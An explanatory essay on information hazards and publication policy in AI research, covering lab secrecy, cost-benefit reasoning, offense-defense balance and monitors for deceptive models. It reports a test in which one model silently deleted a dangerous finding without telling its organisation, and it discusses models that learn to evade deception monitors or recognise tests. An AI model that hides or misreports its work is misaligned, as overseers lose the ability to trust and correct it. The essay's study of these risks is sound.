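# Information hazards and the case for secrecy in advanced AI research

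## What an information hazard is, and how AI research can be one

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2011, and AI researchers use it for findings that might do damage if the wrong people, or too many people, learned them. They disagree about which findings those are. Some would publish most AI research until very powerful systems are close, while others would turn to secrecy much earlier. In practice, the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, decide for themselves whether to write up each result.

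One result of this kind came out in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted figures that his colleagues had long used internally to track their models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Log-perplexity is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, measured on text the model has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. A lower value means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76.

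Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration", because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Labs usually guard such numbers as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Nobody can build a model from the figures, but a rival can see how far behind it is. It also gets a hint of what further progress would bring, since Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He published anyway because he wants the labs to agree on common limits to development, which requires a common measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for sharing the figures "at a real cost to itself". Hard cases are difficult roughly because, as here, the same information helps both people who want to slow the race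 and people who want to win it.

### What the term covers

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom leaves false information aside because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious. An accurate recipe for a nerve agent is therefore an information hazard, but a faked test score is not, even if it causes harm.

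The definition requires only a risk of harm, which people often overlook. According to a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The post suggests the term "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way for the harm to happen, and it warns against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. It also corrects the common misuse of the term to mean only knowledge that harms the person who learns it. In AI, the concern is nearly always harm to other people.

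A hazardous result may still be worth publishing. Bostrom says his catalogue does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and he thinks that in many cases "the best response is no response", since the benefits may be far larger and ignorance has dangers of its own. Where a response is needed, there are alternatives to censorship. A funder can put less money into looking for a certain kind of result, and an author can choose a less dangerous format or, if partial knowledge is the danger, supply the missing information. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many of the insiders who defend secrecy. A company may have a similar interest in secrecy when it says the public is safer not knowing how its product works.

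### How AI knowledge travels

Bostrom also sorts hazards by the form in which the information moves. Four of his six forms matter most for AI: data, ideas, attention and templates. (The remaining two, signaling and evocation, concern what a message reveals about its sender and how vividly someone tells it.)

The danger in a data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that fairly ordinary software can use to run the model. In early 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model made by Facebook's owner Meta, leaked online, and whoever downloaded them could run the model without understanding how Meta had trained it. The leak set off an argument about open research that was still going on when GPT-4 came out weeks later, as Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder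 on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for the technology site The Verge.

Ideas take up much less space. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A suitably prepared team can work out the details, and even just showing that something is possible will help it. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, relying on unnamed sources in a Washington Post report, says that by 2023 Google suspected its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, and that it tightened its publication policy partly for that reason. Pachocki remarks that deep learning has a long history of "simple insights being missed for years". If he is right, a single sentence overheard at a conference could sometimes be more useful than a stolen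 file.

An attention hazard can arise even when everything in a document is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm, or merely to get ahead, has a vast number of options to search, and a pointer to the good ones shortens the search. The relation between computing power and prediction error was already public in 2026; OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had cited published work on it. But Pachocki's post drew the attention of every reader with a large budget to the claims that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that AI systems doing research on pretraining could bring a sudden jump. Silence doesn't fully solve this problem, because clumsy concealment also draws attention. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices the effort to hide an idea will infer that the idea is valuable.

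Templates are examples that others copy, including ways of organising work. The GPT-4 report became one. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits it with influencing the industry's style of reporting by presenting benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. William Falcon, who ran the AI company Lightning AI, worried that others would copy OpenAI's decision to withhold the model's details, which he called a "bad precedent". This form of transfer is easy to overlook because a competitor can imitate a publication policy without learning any technical secrets.

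### Three ways in which a result does harm

The most obvious harm is misuse, where someone uses a result to hurt people. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested how AI models handle such results. They told the models to act as research agents that had just verified a discovery, such as a fast method for factoring very large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption, and to send their organisation a progress report. They told the models that these reports often leak to the military, but not that the discovery was dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the episodes it deleted the result without reporting it. OpenAI's Astra and two models from its competitor Anthropic rarely deleted anything, and always said so when they did. The discoveries were invented, and models may act differently outside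 a staged dilemma. Still, as AI systems do more research, they will make some decisions about disclosure before any human sees the result.

A result can also speed up everyone's capabilities before safety work is ready, even if no one intends harm. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, meaning that progress in a field creates powers with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing at the time. A capability result helps people build more powerful AI systems, while a safety result helps them make systems do what is intended or detect when they do not. Many findings do some of both, so the important measure is the differential effect, which is how much a result helps safety compared with how much it speeds up capabilities. Pachocki thinks that many pretraining advances could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their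 developers intend) and monitoring will probably not keep pace with the full acceleration.

Bostrom describes how a country can speed up an arms race without gaining anything. Suppose that weapons come in generations and that the country cannot keep secrets more than about one generation ahead of its enemy. If it introduces new generations faster, its lead stays the same, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. His example is military, and whether AI secrets leak in this way is an empirical question. If they do, a lab that races to stay ahead mostly moves the whole field forward.

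The remaining harm is false reassurance, in which a result persuades developers that an unsolved problem is solved. For example, a lab might truthfully publish that an audit found no sign of deception in its current model. Pachocki expects the main methods of alignment auditing to degrade further as models improve, and expects models to recognise more often that they are being tested, so a clean audit of one model may mean little for its successor. This case fits Bostrom's definition a little awkwardly, since the finding is true and only the conclusion people draw from it is false. Withholding research may help against misuse or acceleration, but the remedy for an overrated safety method is to publish more about it, especially its failures.

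### What labs keep secret, and why

"Secrecy" in AI covers several different things, and a lab can be open about one while it guards another:

- Ideas and methods: how to arrange the training, which data to use, what the lab tried and abandoned. These live in people's heads and often fit into a conversation.
- Code and weights. These are files, so an outsider has to copy them, but the copy works as well as the original.
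- Evaluation results, meaning what tests have found about a model's abilities and misbehaviour.
- How advanced the lab's systems are, including those it has not released.

In October 2026, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Both companies had previously said that evaluators should be able to publish their findings independently. According to the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carried the story, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over full texts. Another person with knowledge of past dealings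 said that the information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Secrecy about a lab's progress raises a similar problem for the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, but outsiders cannot check such claims while the models remain hidden.

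Some secrecy is meant to prevent harm and some to protect a business. The second kind responds to what Bostrom calls an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a firm's competitors obtain its know-how and weaken its position. One way to tell the two apart is by who may know the secret and how long it is kept. A lab that fears misuse has reason to share a finding with careful people, including competitors, and to keep it from others for as long as the danger lasts, whereas a lab that fears competition will exclude even careful competitors and relax its secrecy once it has made its money. Google's 2023 policy was commercial, since its researchers could publish after the company had had the chance to build their findings into products.

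Security against theft is another separate matter. It is how a lab enforces its decisions about secrecy, whatever its reasons. A company can protect its weights while publishing all its methods, or lose its secrets through a chat program even though it publishes nothing. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192*, an October 2026 newsletter, that red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) got into Anthropic's internal Slack through flaws in third-party software.

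### The GPT-4 report

Commercial and safety motives for secrecy usually occur together. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It did publish test scores, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 placed in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor in the bottom 10%. It also showed that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The formula was *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is compute and *c* is the error that no amount of compute removes. But OpenAI scaled the compute axis of the accompanying graph so that GPT-4 sat at 1, which hid the actual amount. Competitors therefore learned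 that the method worked without learning the numbers, which Bostrom would class as releasing the idea but withholding the data.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, told Vincent the day after GPT-4's launch that many companies wanted to build the same thing, and that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models grew more potent. Of OpenAI's earlier practice of sharing its research openly, he said: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AI will at some point be extremely powerful, giving it away makes no sense. He made the same case at Stanford that April. According to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that openness keeps power from concentrating in the hands of AI's builders, and that current capability was "not that high".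 By Sutskever's account, then, competition was the main reason for secrecy about GPT-4, and the safety argument applied mainly to future models.

Legal risk may have been another reason for the silence about GPT-4's training data, since AI companies faced lawsuits over copyrighted material. When Vincent asked whether it was, Sutskever answered that training data is technology like any other. He did not reply when asked if OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail. Sutskever conceded that if more people studied the models "we would learn more about them", and OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for that purpose.

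OpenAI's leaders have not been consistent about openness since. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly grading of AI developers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of that fall may come from the new indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition, but there were also concrete lapses. Meta, for example, issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. In late 2026 disclosure is uneven. OpenAI is publishing pretraining figures that labs normally hide, but in the index's latest edition developers are still most opaque about their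 training data and compute, and about how people use their models.

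## Weighing one result: publish, delay or withhold

Secrecy about a research result rarely lasts, because another team eventually finds the same result, copies it or receives a leak. After that, the world is much as it would have been if the first team had published. The choice to publish, delay or withhold therefore matters mainly during the time to rediscovery, the period before others have the result.

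### A simple calculation

Suppose others would take *T* months to rediscover a result, and each month of general availability brings a benefit *b* and a harm *h*. Suppose also that keeping the result secret causes a fixed loss *k*, which includes the resources spent on security and the work that colleagues can't do because they don't know the result. Compared with a world where the result stays hidden without that loss, publishing is worth *T*(*b* − *h*) and withholding is worth −*k*.

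To illustrate with made-up numbers, let *b* = 2, *h* = 3 and *k* = 4, so that each month of availability does one unit of net damage. If rediscovery is six months away (*T* = 6), publishing scores −6 and withholding −4, so the team should withhold. If it is three months away, publishing scores −3 and withholding −4, so the team should publish even though the result does more harm than good. The break-even point is *k*/(*h* − *b*), or four months here. When *b* is at least as large as *h*, publishing scores higher than withholding for any *T*.

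Arguments about whether a result is "dangerous" are mostly about *h*, but *h* alone doesn't determine the decision. The break-even point is also very sensitive to *h*, falling from eight months to two as *h* rises from 2.5 to 4. Nobody can estimate the monthly harm of an AI paper that precisely, so the arithmetic is mostly useful for showing which estimate the decision depends on.

A small chance of a very large loss can decide the comparison. Suppose that publishing three months early also brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 500 units. That adds an expected loss of 5, so the value of publishing falls from −3 to −8 and withholding is clearly better. The decision then depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical settings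 with high uncertainty, and for harms that are hard to quantify. One alternative they describe is to test each option against many plausible futures and see where it fails, as planners do for climate risk, though its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

Publication is also irreversible, whereas a team that withholds a result can still publish it later, so a short wait is valuable when *b* and *h* are uncertain. Suppose the team thinks *h* is equally likely to be 1 or 5, which still averages 3, and one month of testing would reveal which. With *T* at six months, the team waits and incurs the full secrecy cost of 4. If *h* turns out to be 1, it publishes and gains 5 over the remaining five months, for a total of +1. If *h* turns out to be 5, it keeps withholding and ends at −4. The average is −1.5, which is better than publishing at once (−6) or never (−4). With *T* at three months,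 waiting averages −3 and only ties with publishing at once, because only two months remain to use what the team has learned.

In the formula, the world after rediscovery is the same whether the team publishes or withholds, which is wrong if defenders can use the time before rediscovery to prepare. If the team privately warns people who can build a defence, the result may do much less damage when it spreads. But publication might bring more defenders to the problem sooner. Which effect is larger depends on whether a defence is possible.

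### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the most detailed account of how to judge whether publishing a piece of research gives more help to people who would misuse it than to people who would stop them. They were at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and wrote the paper after a year of argument over GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights OpenAI had at first withheld.

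Attackers may not need the paper, since some could make the discovery themselves or get it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging whether attackers need it by looking only at the most capable ones. A state's disinformation agency may employ good AI researchers, but many other wrongdoers have little talent or computing power. Many people who could rebuild a model from a paper could never have come up with the idea themselves.

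Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A publication may contain everything they need, or it may be useless without a large investment and a lot of other knowledge. It therefore helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too, for instance by using a detector's design to evade it.

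Who falls in that zone depends on what the authors release. A deep insight mostly helps strong teams that were already close to it. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones could write their own from the paper. Trained weights help teams that can't afford the training. A single decision about whether to publish is therefore too coarse, because authors can release some of these and withhold others.

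Defenders, too, may not need a warning. The misuse may be obvious, and a large company such as Facebook, with many AI researchers, may well find the insight without help. The value of publication also depends on how many people would start looking for a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it spreads. The owner of a website can fix a flaw once for everybody, but a fix that requires millions of people to change their habits may never take hold.

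Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They argue from the general character of AI and didn't count cases. They also consider only deliberate misuse, leaving out economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what labs are doing, so a paper can help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

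### Why software bugs are a poor guide

AI researchers took much of their thinking about disclosure from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term, and its critics also borrowed from that field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and published the code, arguing that bad actors could build their own anyway and that defenders needed something to study. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, compared releasing his team's text generator to information security research.

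The argument for publishing works well for software bugs. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Bugs are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well know about the bug already. Publishing it after a short private warning to the vendor therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

The argument for publishing a security flaw fails when the flaw can't be patched. In 2003 a security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, since the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

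AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A detector might help, but a company would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and tolerate false alarms about real callers. Telling the public to be more suspicious also makes people distrust true information.

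Some AI flaws resemble software bugs. If someone finds a phrase that gets past a chatbot's refusals, and the chatbot runs on the company's own servers, the company can change the system for every user at once. In that case, it makes sense to warn the company privately and then publish. But if people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't update their copies to block the phrase.

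### The marginal-risk objection

Advocates of open science reply that much of the harm critics attribute to publication would happen anyway, so publication should be judged by its marginal risk, the additional risk compared with what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the most careful version of this objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which is about models with publicly available weights. Several of them worked for organisations that release such models. They argue that a language model that explains something about pathogens adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

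They ask anyone who claims a risk to take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists already.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show evidence of additional risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, six were incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little to the threat from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerably to the threat from sexual images of real people made without their consent, where the tools run on a phone and the safeguards are easy to remove.

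The cybersecurity judgment dates from February 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues stated that it assumed no dramatic change in the balance between offence and defence as models improved. By September 2026 Anthropic thought it necessary to block some high-risk cybersecurity tasks in its general-use model. The 2024 judgment therefore needs checking before anyone reuses it, though Anthropic's decision doesn't prove that open models now add a lot of risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model which only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. A comparison on release day can also miss later changes, because users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and weaken its protections.

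The objection is right that *h* in the calculation above should include only additional harm, but this becomes a problem when the baseline is whatever a competitor did last. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk didn't meaningfully rise and OpenAI announced the change.

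Such a step would leave misuse risk unchanged only if bad actors knew about the riskier rival model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. They remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe how the total risk can grow gradually while every company truthfully reports adding only a little.

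A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third can say that it adds less than three percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how one developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is intolerable.

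"Someone else will publish it soon" is the same argument applied to papers. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set it aside and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This conflicts with the calculation, in which a rival's coming publication shortens *T*. They advise it because *T* partly depends on everyone's policy, and will be shorter if each lab publishes because it expects the others to than if they all hold back. Still, a researcher who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week achieves very little by staying silent, so the advice works better as a norm for the field than as a guide to a decision like this one.

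### Between publication and silence

Most real decisions are about intermediate options, which appeal because they can remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. In the invented example, suppose a redacted paper keeps three quarters of the benefit (*b* = 1.5) and a third of the harm (*h* = 1), while guarding the rest still subtracts 4 from the score. The redacted paper scores −1 at six months and −2.5 at three months, better in both cases than full publication or complete silence.

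- **Delay** is worth its cost only if something happens in the meantime, such as a vendor writing a patch or the authors finishing a test. In software the wait is often about a month. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated GPT-2, used that comparison to criticise OpenAI's delay of several months.
- **Redaction** means publishing the finding without its most usable parts. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4's compute was an example. The contents list of one safety report from Anthropic has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", which at least tells readers that something is missing.
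- **Staged release** widens access step by step. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first offers a model through its own servers, looks for dangerous features, and releases the weights only if it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. Every step before the weights is reversible.
- **Sharing with named people** gives the result to those who can check it or act on it. In April 2026 OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio about a week with two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, with the biological content filter on the interface switched off.
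- **Structured access** lets outsiders use or study a system under conditions, without its weights or methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the general-use form, has additional safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Researchers can combine these options, and each comes in degrees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of information that a company could give outside evaluators. At the comprehensive level, a company might share a detailed breakdown of its training data and examples from fine-tuning. Evaluators can then judge the model more accurately, but more information could leak.

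A team can also publish without publicity. A modest paper among thousands will mostly reach specialists who search for it, while a famous researcher's keynote with working code would bring the same idea to a much wider audience. Avoiding publicity is a weak protection, and Bostrom's warning that conspicuous concealment can draw attention to an idea applies here too.

Groups that often face these decisions would benefit from agreeing on guidance before a result arrives, when nobody's career depends on the answer. The guidance should cover whom to consult, who may see a result that might be unsafe to publish, and what precautions apply to experiments on it, such as a limit on computing power. Three rough scales can help sort results: how much of a missing ingredient for powerful AI the result supplies, how close it is to a working method, and how surprising it would be to others in the field.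 A vague idea that many people have had rates low on all three.

The guidance should cover rare, extreme cases even if they never come up, because one could outweigh all the routine ones. Ideally, a group wouldn't start work it expects to have to hide, but the implications often become clear only halfway through. Written guidance also carries a risk, because a precise list of what the group thinks is still missing for advanced AI would help anyone trying to build it.

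### A new training method

Few criminals could use a technique that gets the same performance from half the computing power, because training a large model would still cost too much. Publishing it would mainly help well-funded developers who hadn't thought of it. Most of them mean no harm, but they might build more powerful systems sooner, perhaps carelessly. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their factors apply to careless users as well as malicious ones.

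Defenders have little to gain. Knowing how to train a model more cheaply helps a safety researcher with a small budget, but it does little to protect anyone from models that others train with the same knowledge. A general increase in capability cannot be patched. The economic benefit may be large, however, and should be counted in *b*.

So the case for secrecy is strongest when the method is a big and surprising step, because *T* is then likely to be long. For a minor refinement that several labs are probably testing already, *T* is short and secrecy does little to justify its drawbacks. The authors should judge the line of research as well as the paper. For example, one objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that the model's text was too hard to direct for use in propaganda, but later models soon began to remove that weakness. If the method also helps safety research, its differential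 effect matters too.

### A dangerous-capability evaluation

Suppose a lab has tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. It can release the score, a description of the test method, the test questions, and the model's answers separately. Outsiders need the score and the method to judge the risk and prepare. An attacker would learn most from the answers, and perhaps from the questions, which point to the steps that experts consider difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that such reports can also create attention hazards, and it proposes three tiers of reporting to deal with this.

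*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a developer should state, among other things, how many questions the test had, how the answers were scored, which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, and what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the public report, so readers know that someone without a stake in the product has seen what was left out.

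Actual reports are less consistent in what they disclose. Anthropic's 2025 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) described a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. This example shows that a developer can describe such a test in some detail without publishing the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists that trial and none from the six other companies it covers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds that each includes useful details that the others omit.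 Safety is unlikely to explain all these omissions, since a competitor had already disclosed the same kind of detail.

When a lab withholds details of its evaluations, outsiders can't tell a good test from a bad one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that methods and results are often very opaque, "perhaps to reduce infohazard risks", and that outsiders know very little about the quality of most evaluations that aren't public benchmarks. A company could use the same explanation to hide a weak test or an alarming one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports explain how their authors balanced transparency against misuse, and how they dealt with the risk that unfavourable evaluations go unreported. It also covers cryptographic commitments, in which a lab publishes a short code computed from a hidden document and can later prove that it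 hasn't altered the document.

Anthropic has tried using its model Mythos 5 as an internal check on a draft risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the report omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with an acknowledgment that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment. This kind of check may catch careless redactions, but it can't replace an outside reader, who must also be free to disagree in public. That is why the labs' reported wish to control what evaluators publish matters so much.

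For this kind of result, labs should by default publish the score, the method and the conclusion, and restrict access to the questions and answers. A lab needs a much better reason to withhold the score as well, because the warning is in the score.

### A tool for detecting misbehaviour

Suppose, finally, that a team builds a monitor that detects when an AI model is deceiving its users. All developers of powerful models could use it, and there are few enough of them that it could spread quickly. In this respect it is much more like a software patch than most AI research is. Withholding it would leave other labs' models unmonitored, so *b* is large.

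Publishing a detector is risky because people can train against it. Grover's creators filtered its articles with their own detector and found that those that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. With a monitor of model behaviour, the person most likely to train against it is a developer who rewards a model for passing the monitor and ends up, perhaps without intending to, with a model that deceives in ways the monitor misses. Details of the tool could also end up in the text from which later models learn. Authors can guard against this by including a canary, a unique string that lets developers find the document and exclude it from training data, but only developers who look for the string will do so.

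The team should publish the general method and its known failures, so that others can build their own monitors without trusting them too much. It should share the trained detector, its thresholds and its test cases only with developers and evaluators who agree not to train against them. If a detector stops working as soon as its general principle is public, it was probably too fragile to rely on, and other developers need to know that.

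## Safety research that also advances capabilities

Publishing decisions are hardest for safety results that also make AI systems more powerful. Suppose a team finds a better way to predict which plans a human would approve. The method helps developers keep a model's behavior in line with what people want, but it works by making the model better at predicting people and understanding plans, which is useful for almost any task. Better control has a similar side effect, because a company that can reliably steer a powerful system can sell it for more uses.

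Safety results differ a lot in how much they also advance capabilities. A tool that shows how a network reached a decision mostly helps people check that decision. A network design that learns from fewer examples does little by itself to make the system's goals safer, even if a safety team invented it.

### The ratio of safety to capability effects

One rule for such cases is to publish a result only if its ratio of safety to capability effects is high enough for publication to improve the overall outlook. Measuring both effects in time makes the rule more precise. Suppose safety researchers need *S* months to learn how to make very powerful AI safe, and developers need *C* months to build it. Publishing a result shortens *S* by *s* and *C* by *c*. This widens the safety margin, *C* − *S*, when *s*/*c* is greater than 1. The rule would allow publishing a result that saves safety researchers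 four months and brings powerful AI one month closer, but not one that saves them one month and brings it four months closer, even though the second result also advances safety.

It follows from the rule that work with a low ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress should usually not be done at all. A team that keeps a dangerous result secret still risks a leak and gets no outside criticism. It could have spent the time on something it was free to publish. Some researchers disagree because they think nobody can design constraints for a powerful system without first knowing how it will work. If they are right, safety research has to include some work with a low ratio, and much of it can't start until dangerous systems are close.

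The ratio is hard to estimate. *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment work, includes the remark that people can often judge it only in hindsight. A record of harmless publications is also weak evidence that the next one will be safe, because a few findings have most of the impact. In 2023, alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan warned that five minor publications without bad effects don't show that a major one will be harmless. When the estimate is very uncertain, an author can show the work to five or twenty people before publishing and ask what they would do with it.

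### When a partial solution does harm

A result can pass the ratio test and still do damage. Suppose a method adds nothing to capabilities and solves a large part of the alignment problem. It might, for example, let developers specify the right goal for a model without ensuring that the model adopts the goal instead of pretending to. If large developers wrongly conclude that the method is enough, they may build a system that they would otherwise have delayed. The researchers who found it then have a reason to withhold it, at least if they expect powerful AI to arrive before anyone solves the rest of the problem or convinces the developers that it exists.

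The obvious reply is that the authors can publish the method together with its flaws. That works if readers accept that the flaws matter, but the developers most likely to misuse a partial solution may be the ones who think deceptive models are a fantasy. A better reply is that many developers would go ahead with no solution at all, in which case a flawed one hardly changes what they do. Secrecy also prevents other people from finding the missing part, so the team that hides its work has to complete the solution alone. (Some people who make this reply would accept secrecy later, once a single group could plausibly do that.)

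The objection is strongest when a developer's decision to proceed depends on having a safety method to cite. Such dependence has become more plausible as companies have adopted safety frameworks that tie release to safeguards.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies how a neural network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability does this in detail, by identifying the internal parts that carry out a particular computation. If it worked well enough, developers could look for deception inside a model instead of relying on its outputs. They could also use it to find out why a model performs badly and fix the problem. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) points out that models people don't understand are harder to improve and riskier to rely on.

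Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that interpretability research should eventually become private. He supported the research and guessed that it was not yet near any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. He also thought it was important to grow the field, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious capability improvements, and have to go private, before it made AI safe. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use their understanding to advance capabilities. He added that anyone who wants more secrecy in AI should start with open capability research, long before worrying about interpretability.

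Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability research could speed up capabilities. Trying to make a network easier to understand might also make it more efficient, although they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might give capability researchers an idea, and Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers where it had. Better tools might also make it faster to change a model and check the effect. They suspected that the more useful interpretability becomes for alignment, the more harm it could do, so the field might have been harmless so far only because its tools were still poor.

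Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked for an opinion for their post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, thinks that proper alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Since people found current designs mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork", he expects that anyone who understood them that well could improve on them enormously. A commenter on the post makes a similar argument, comparing neural networks to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

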